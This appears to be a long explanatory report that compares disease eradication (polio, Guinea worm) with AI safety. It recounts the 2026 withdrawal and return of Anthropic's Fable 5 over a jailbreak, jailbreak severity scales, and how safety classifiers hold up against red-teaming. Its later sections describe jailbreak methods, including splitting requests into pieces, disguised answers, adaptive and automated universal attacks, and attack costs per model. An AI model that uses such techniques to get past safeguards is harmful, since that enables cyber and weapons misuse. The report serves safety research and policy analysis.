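Recent polio totals show how hard it is to get from a few cases to none. Harris (2026) gives 12 wild polio cases worldwide in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. In 2026 cases fell in Pakistan and rose in Afghanistan, the two countries where wild polio remains. Pakistan had nine cases by 25 November, according to *Polio This Week* (2026), the bulletin of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative. Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025. Afghan health authorities attributed this to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, where the virus was still circulating, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers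 6 new polio cases* (2026). Vaccinators have trouble reaching parts of north-west Pakistan, and The Express Tribune's *2 new polio cases confirmed in K-P* (2026) links two cases there to "access constraints".

The campaign's own vaccine has created a second problem. The oral vaccine contains live but weakened poliovirus, which multiplies in the child's gut and produces strong immunity there. The child then sheds the vaccine virus, which can immunise other people who pick it up. The virus soon runs out of susceptible people in a well-vaccinated community, but where coverage is poor it keeps spreading and mutating. Some mutations undo the weakening, and after roughly a year or more of circulation the virus can paralyse people much as the wild one does. Epidemiologists call this form circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. The usual way to stop an outbreak is to give more oral vaccine, which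 can start another outbreak if the response also misses many children.

With wild type 2 poliovirus gone, health authorities withdrew the type 2 component from the routine oral vaccine in April 2016 to remove the source of vaccine-derived type 2 virus. Some of that virus was already circulating, and children born after the change had little gut immunity to it. Outbreaks grew, and vaccine-derived type 2 has since paralysed more than 3,000 children. Harris reports 524 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived polio in 23 countries in 2023, against 12 from wild virus. Nigeria alone had 52 type 2 cases in the twelve months to February 2026, according to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026). Since 2021 teams have used a redesigned type 2 vaccine that is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis, although it too has occasionally led to circulating virus.

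An injected vaccine made from killed virus cannot cause such outbreaks. It protects the recipient from paralysis, but it gives weaker immunity in the gut than the oral vaccine, so the virus can still spread through vaccinated people. It also costs more and requires trained staff. Some people with damaged immune systems excrete the oral vaccine virus for unknown lengths of time, so it is hard to know when vaccination can safely stop. Lederberg thought it would be ironic if the world had to keep vaccinating to protect itself from the vaccine. The smallpox vaccine never posed this problem because it used a different virus, which could not turn into smallpox.

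### Guinea worm and the dogs of Chad

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking water that contains tiny infected water fleas. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin, usually on the leg. The pain is intense, and when patients cool the wound in a pond, the worm releases its larvae into the water. No vaccine or drug exists for the disease. Campaign workers give out cloth filters, treat ponds with a chemical that kills water fleas, and keep patients away from water until the worm is out.

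These simple measures nearly eliminated human cases. *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*, by Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues, reports a decline from an estimated 3.5 million human cases in 20 countries in 1986, when the World Health Assembly first called for elimination, to 15 in 2024. The Carter Center, the charity founded by former US president Jimmy Carter, leads the campaign. Its *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten cases for 2025, the fewest ever.

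Chad seemed to have eliminated Guinea worm in 1999. According to the Carter Center's *Chad*, new cases appeared more than a decade later, and by 2012 health workers were finding the same worm in dogs. Dogs become infected when they eat raw fish or fish guts or drink contaminated water. A dog with an emerging worm can then walk into a pond and contaminate it for everyone. In 2025 the campaign recorded ten human cases and 684 animal infections. Genetic analysis described in the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #331* (2026) found that the worms in people, dogs and cats form one population, and confirmed that every affected country was missing some infections.

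In 2023 WHO changed its definition of Guinea worm eradication to require at least three years without adult worms emerging in animals as well as people, anywhere in the world. Cameroon's experience shows why animals need to be included. The country eliminated the disease in 1997 and received a WHO certificate in 2007, but in 2019 it found infections that had come from neighbouring Chad. Hopkins and colleagues write that Cameroon mobilised slowly, which gave the worm time to re-establish itself. By 2025 Cameroon had 445 of the world's 694 known infections in people and animals, and all 445 were in animals (The Carter Center, 2026).

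Campaign workers can reach many of these animals because most of the dogs have owners who can tie them up during the transmission season. In this respect the dogs are closer to the cattle that carried rinderpest than to the monkeys that carry yellow fever. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026) reports that Chad has reduced infections in dogs by 92 percent since 2020. Cameroon found 88 infected animals in the first four months of 2026, down from 250 in the same period a year earlier. Wild hosts are harder to manage because workers cannot tether them and must treat their drinking water instead. Baboons appear to be sustaining the worm in Ethiopia, and South Sudan has found it in wild cats and civets. Infections in Ethiopian baboons have fallen by 76 percent since 2020, which suggests that even this reservoir can shrink.

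Ethiopia had one human case of Guinea worm in January 2026, in a man who had drunk from forest ponds that baboons also used. In July, Studio Tamani reported another in Mali, which had had no human cases in 2024 or 2025, in *Macina : un cas humain de ver de Guinée enregistré, la sensibilisation renforcée* (2026). WHO concedes in *Dracunculiasis eradication* (2026) that eradication has been more complex and taken longer than planned, and that the target "still feels some distance away".

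### The cost of the last cases

The Ethiopian patient entered a containment centre before his worm emerged, so it contaminated no water. A response team still visited 3,286 households, interviewed 13,056 people, examined more than 1,100 dogs and cats and treated 17 water sources. The team found no other infections. In 2024, when there were 15 human cases, volunteers across the affected countries kept 7,891 villages under active surveillance.

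Costs on this scale are hard to avoid near zero. A campaign spends some money on each case and a fixed amount, F, on searching for infections and protecting everyone at risk. If each case costs v and there are n cases, the average cost per case is

F/n + v.

If F is $50 million a year and v is $100, the average cost per case is $150 with a million cases and just over $5 million with ten. The fixed costs may even rise as cases fall, because the remaining infections tend to be in war zones and remote settlements, and because a programme has to search more carefully to show that none are left. Pakistan had six polio cases by early October 2026, and by then it had run four large vaccination campaigns that reached more than 45 million children several times, according to Herriman (2026), in *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*. In 2017 the global polio programme spent about $1 billion, and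 wild virus paralysed 22 children, so the programme spent roughly $45 million per case.

Some public health experts have concluded that this money would do more good elsewhere. In 2006 Isao Arita, who had led the smallpox programme in its final years, Frank Fenner, who had chaired the commission that certified its success, and a colleague argued that the world should switch from eradicating polio to controlling it, partly because polio was a much less favourable target than smallpox. Other critics object that eradication campaigns take staff and money from weak health systems, especially in Africa, where malaria or diarrhoea kills far more children. They would prefer to reduce a disease until it is no longer a major public health problem, then spend the remaining money on ordinary clinics. The historian Nancy Leys Stepan, in Rorotoko, describes eradication campaigns as "amongst the most costly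 and complex efforts ever undertaken in international health".

Defenders of eradication reply that the budget should be divided by the number of cases that would occur if the work stopped, not by this year's cases. In Ceylon in 1963, spraying would have looked far too expensive for 17 malaria cases, but it was holding back an epidemic of more than half a million. In 2007 Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens modelled the choice for polio, using northern India as their main example. They found that eradication, if technically achievable, would lead to fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if finishing required several billion dollars more. The worst policy was to cut vaccination when cases fell and restore it after each outbreak. Lederberg adds that abandoning a campaign halfway would waste the money already invested and damage public trust in expert advice.

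Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. India, which many had considered the hardest place to eliminate polio, had its last wild case in January 2011, so the critics were too pessimistic about what intensive vaccination could do. But nearly twenty years after Thompson and Tebbens published their model, the campaign still hasn't reached the point where savings begin, and most of the recent paralysis has come from vaccine-derived virus. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) lists funding gaps among the threats to eradication, the kind of wavering Thompson and Tebbens warned about.

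The economic case for eradication depends heavily on whether it is technically achievable. No amount of money would have removed the yellow fever virus from the forest, so vaccination was the better use of funds. Guinea worm eradication may still be achievable because most of the infected animals have owners. Results for malaria have varied by country. Sri Lanka eliminated it on the second attempt, while in much of Africa, controlling the disease without eliminating it has saved millions of lives but requires continued funding from donors and governments.

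## Fable 5: a government asks for a model that cannot be jailbroken

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak. According to press accounts, it wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Less than three weeks later, it let the model return with safeguards that were stronger but still imperfect. The World Health Assembly took fourteen years to make a similar change of position, when it accepted that many countries could only control malaria.

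### From release to withdrawal

The dispute began with an earlier model, Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the general public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in April the company gave access to 12 American technology and finance firms so they could repair their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, later grew to include foreign organisations. The Trump administration approved a list of 111, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also fighting the government in court over the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models.

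On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a White House call arranged for another purpose, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies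 contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic says a caller gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The requirement covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

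Talks in Washington on Monday 15 June ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails "that can't be bypassed". The essay *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End* quotes Wired's report that the Commerce Department had made Fable's return "contingent upon fully resolving the jailbreak concerns". It also cites Politico's report that by 18 June the administration had conceded that no model could be completely jailbreak-proof. The two sides had started work on a way to grade how serious a jailbreak is.

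Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick cleared it for a list of approved organisations on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government could decide who used Mythos 5, so less depended on whether a user could jailbreak it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

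### The case for withdrawing the model

Because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, only its safeguards kept users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. A hole in those safeguards could therefore matter much more than one in a weaker model's. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

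Amazon had found its bypass in at most two days. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model that quickly, foreign adversaries could too. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this suspicion, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

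Nobody could be sure on 12 June how much a determined attacker could get with the technique, either, since it might be more than the researchers had obtained in their test. There were other reasons for caution. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed, within hours, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges. Within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out largely by itself. Keeping a model offline for a few weeks is also easier to reverse than an attack on a bank or a power grid.

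The government's original demand, as officials described it, was that Anthropic fix the reported jailbreak or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. Fixing one known jailbreak is a much smaller task than building a model that cannot be jailbroken. The larger demand appears in press accounts of the following week, after the first talks had failed.

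Officials also said they were not applying this standard to the whole industry. One told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos, and that any model at or above its level would have to go through the administration. This partly answers Anthropic's warning that the government's standard would halt all new releases. But the exemption would have covered fewer new models as the industry advanced. In a later safety report, Anthropic found that its next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in its tests of hacking ability.

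### The case for leaving it online

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated Amazon's tests, weaker models such as its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

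The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert, reached a similar conclusion. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting software flaws, received Amazon's paper from Anthropic and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws. Their successful requests were for ordinary defensive work, and they needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

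One of the outputs was a demonstration exploit, and Anthropic lists developing exploits among the things Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop. This fits less well with Anthropic's description of the bypass as reaching only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Moussouris called the same output a script for testing a patch. Both descriptions can be right, because a defender can use a program that triggers a flaw to check whether a repair has worked, and an attacker can use it to learn how to exploit the flaw on unrepaired machines.

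Later findings support Anthropic's warning about how a standard of zero jailbreaks would affect the rest of the industry. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models. One of these jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks.

A mathematical proof also gives reason to doubt that any developer could meet a demand for zero jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find a remaining bypass or how much damage it would allow. A government could accept the proof and still reasonably insist that bypasses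 be rare, hard to find and of little use.

More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the bypass was. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model that week to take over a machine with ransomware. He thought the government would do better to strengthen computer systems than to police one model.

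Others objected to how the government had acted. Anthropic agreed that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written export law with publicly accessible AI systems in mind. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. A company that expects to lose its product over a reported jailbreak has a reason not to report one, much like the Indian health units that hid smallpox cases.

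### What the two sides settled on

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

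Even a 99 percent blocking rate leaves room for persistence. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,

or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and what got through here was of little value. But the calculation shows why Anthropic also monitors for repeated attempts and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

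The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was wrong that Anthropic could not block the technique, but she had correctly predicted that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she called the result "friendly fire" and added that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. In October Anthropic let more vetted security professionals use its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This probably does little for a small software team that never applies.

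Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the models and their safeguards before release, working alongside Anthropic's staff. The company also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and supply computing power for government tests. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

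In the terms used for diseases, officials had asked for the elimination of infection and settled for control. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick based his decision on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He was judging whether the risk had become acceptable, and both sides expected more jailbreaks. Only the technique in Amazon's report was close to being eliminated, and only on Anthropic's own service, since other models could still produce the same output. The government's reasons for giving way are less clear. The technical arguments may have persuaded it, but it was also under pressure from security experts and from foreign politicians alarmed that Washington could switch off a model their countries used.

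### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, nobody had agreed on how much harm from jailbreaks was acceptable. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes:

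1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
2. **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works on.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to mount a real attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the evaluator stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which evaluators may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across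 many attack tasks is CJS-4, while one that yields a harmless database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

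If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and it closely fits the company's position. The reasoning is still sound for a single jailbreak, because blocking it does little good if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere.

Capability gain works less well as a measure for the industry as a whole. Suppose ten companies release models with the same dangerous ability, and attackers know how to jailbreak all of them. Each company can truthfully report that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers can get the same help from the other nine. All ten jailbreaks would score zero on capability gain even though attackers had become much more dangerous. A regulator would need to track the total harm that attackers can do as well as what each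 new jailbreak adds.

CNAS had published its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic announced its proposal. The two overlap considerably.

| What the evaluator judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unblocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
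| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Length of task it survives | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long autonomous work |

Depth is a useful addition because a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer leaves most of the work to the attacker, while one that lasts through hours of autonomous work may leave very little. In a related criticism, Resilient Cyber faults Anthropic's draft for leaving out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

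The two proposals differ more over who should judge jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and assessing its severity. In June this would have given officials an independent answer on whether weaker models could do the same, which was the central factual question. Resilient Cyber also doubts that the companies whose models are being assessed should own the scale. It prefers an established industry body such as OWASP, a software security organisation already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

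Neither proposal sets the severity at which a government should take a model off the market. CNAS lists possible responses, from blocking the technique to checking users' identities or cutting off public access, but says only that higher risk warrants a stronger and faster response. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft, and no government or rival developer appears to have adopted it.

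## Safety classifiers: how far the cost of a jailbreak has risen

When Fable 5 went back online, both Anthropic and the US government expected someone to get past its safeguards again. How well such a defence works therefore depends on how much work a jailbreak takes and how much the attacker gets out of it. Between 2024 and 2025, the time an expert needed to break the best-defended models rose from minutes to hours, and the defence has since become much cheaper to run. But other leading models still break quickly, and several mathematical proofs suggest that no filter will ever catch everything.

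### Building a filter from a written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic still builds on. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a model may and may not help with. For chemistry, it might allow questions about storing bleach safely and forbid instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model uses the list to write many sample requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden, and the researchers add reworded versions and a large pool of harmless text. They then train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier checks the user's request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

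Because the training examples are synthetic, the company can respond to a new threat by editing the policy, generating new examples and retraining, without first collecting examples of real misuse.

Anthropic has published the policy behind Fable 5's hacking classifiers, which sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply.
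- **High-risk dual use:** everyday work for security professionals, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test it.
- **Low-risk dual use:** mostly defensive work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.
- **Benign:** debugging, installing patches, analysing logs.

The classifiers are supposed to block everything in the top two categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, which make up much of the safety margin. The policy doesn't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or other hacking, so even a perfect hacking classifier wouldn't stop most of them. Within the policy's scope, the classifiers have a large effect. Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 says the model performs about as well on hacking tests as the older Opus 4.8, because the classifiers pass hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

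A classifier gives each request a score, and a company can adjust the margin by choosing the score at which it blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them dangerous. At one threshold, the classifier blocks eight of the ten, along with 500 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it blocks all ten, along with 5,000 harmless ones. Catching the last two dangerous requests therefore means blocking 4,500 more harmless ones. Even at the higher threshold, over 98 percent of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

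### Four versions under attack

Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the 2025 system without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run. A revised version refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and needed 23 percent more computation. Anthropic's researchers considered even that too much for everyday use.

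In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses they found by continuing to attack the design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it meant little to anyone who had not seen the question. The input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer, so the researchers built an "exchange classifier" that checks each answer together with its question.

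Attacks of this kind also make the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions, its score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter to ask for weapon instructions may therefore receive wrong ones. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

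The exchange classifier was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. Because most traffic is plainly harmless, the researchers screened it first with a classifier that needs less compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

They then replaced the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

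P(harmful) = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one). A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The researchers train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't cause a false alarm.

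The probe and the external classifier also tend to make different mistakes, more so than two external classifiers do. Using both therefore makes an attack harder, since it has to defeat both at once. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

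For each version, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers to all eight.

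| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid programme | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

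The drop in computing overhead is the clearest result. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the final system received far fewer attempts than the 2025 design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some rounds, and the classifiers guarded different models.

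Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but a similar group of experts might also have broken it.

The refusal rates suggest that the trade-off between safety and false positives can improve. The final system refused one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, compared with one in 260 in the 2025 paper. Much of that gain came before the new design, since the later version of the 2025 system in the table already refused only about one in 1,400. However, these classifiers cover only weapons that few people have an innocent reason to ask about. Fable 5's hacking classifiers have to handle ordinary programming work, where harmful and legitimate requests are much more alike.

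### What a jailbreak costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological weapons, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the earlier model, because a publicly known technique still worked. For the later model, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and a new technique. AISI had still broken every system it had tested.

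Most of this progress came from companies' spending on defences. In a public attack competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan, differences in the models' general ability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in how well they resisted, although people had hoped that smarter models would recognise attempts to trick them. The improvement can also be narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological weapons requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

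An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these times suggest, because OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. But an attacker who copies a finished technique skips the search altogether. A 30-hour search is a much greater obstacle if the company blocks each jailbreak within a day, so that the attacker has to keep finding new ones, than if a jailbreak works for six months.

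Attackers' tools are also improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system that government testers used to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies expects both sides to keep improving and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it".

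FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tried to estimate the dollar cost of jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (July 2026) broke publicly known techniques into 67 building blocks, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together, using harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of these fields.

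| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted the jailbreak attempts. Newer models were not always better. The biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but in the other fields Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Finding a universal jailbreak for hacking alone cost an estimated $24 on Grok 4.5.

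FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that these figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own toolkit, and that buyers would not necessarily pay these prices on a market. The jailbreak counts for the two weak models are probably too low, because a check against human judgements found that the automated graders missed about 24 percent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only about 2 percent of failed ones.

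Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Such attacks work best against well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by a laboratory at the Italian research institute AI4I, tried automated attacks with 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all those that used fixed disguises. Most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

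Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, yet CNAS reported that AISI had jailbroken it within hours. The difference in method helps explain this, since FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks, while AISI's experts could study the model and adapt. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. That is consistent with AISI's result if its technique did not work across a whole class of requests.

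Some claims of success turn out to be empty. In June a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and shared examples with Anthropic. Eduard Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information already available to the public. Independent testing is the obvious way to settle such disputes, but companies have to grant access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

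An attacker can switch models, so help that every model can give costs only as much as jailbreaking the least protected one, which was $58 in FAR.AI's test. Fable 5's safeguards matter most for abilities that other models lack, and competing models usually gain those abilities later. AISI therefore describes strong safeguards on the most capable models as a way to delay misuse and give defenders time to prepare.

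The companies with weaker defences could make their models more expensive to jailbreak fairly easily. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Its proposed minimum standard would require companies to stop attacks that anyone can find cheaply by automated means. Meeting that standard would block the $58 attack but would not make a model secure.

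### Many attempts at a small chance

Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on combining language models with formal logic, argues in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* that a safeguard has to withstand a whole campaign of attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for 100 attempts on Fable 5's new classifier: if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

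1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. Goertzel approximates this chance by multiplying the number of attempts by p, which works only while the result is small. For 3,000 attempts, it would give a probability of 3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

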